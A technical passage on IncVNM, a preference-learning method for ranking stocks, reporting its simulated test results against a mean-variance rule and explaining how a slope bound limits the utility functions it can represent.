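They tested the system on the shares of 463 large American companies, with a simulated user who disliked risk. After 580 lists of eight shares, they compared each method's top eight with the user's true ranking, averaging over all the lists. IncVNM's choices were off by a total of about 7 places, compared with 117 for a fixed rule that traded average return against variance. When half of the click sequences contained an error, IncVNM's total rose to 18. The test favours IncVNM, because the simulated user maximised the expected utility of a single number. Real investors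 may also care about other properties of a company.

The slope bound can also exclude the preferences that matter most. The simulated user's utility for a monthly return x was 1 − 0.8e^(−6x), which has a slope of 4.8 at zero and about 29 at a loss of 30%. A designer who set the bound L at 10 could represent this user's attitude to small losses, but beyond a loss of about 12% would understate how much utility each further loss removes. A bound high enough for large losses also allows steep slopes everywhere else, so the system needs more breakpoints to guarantee the same accuracy.
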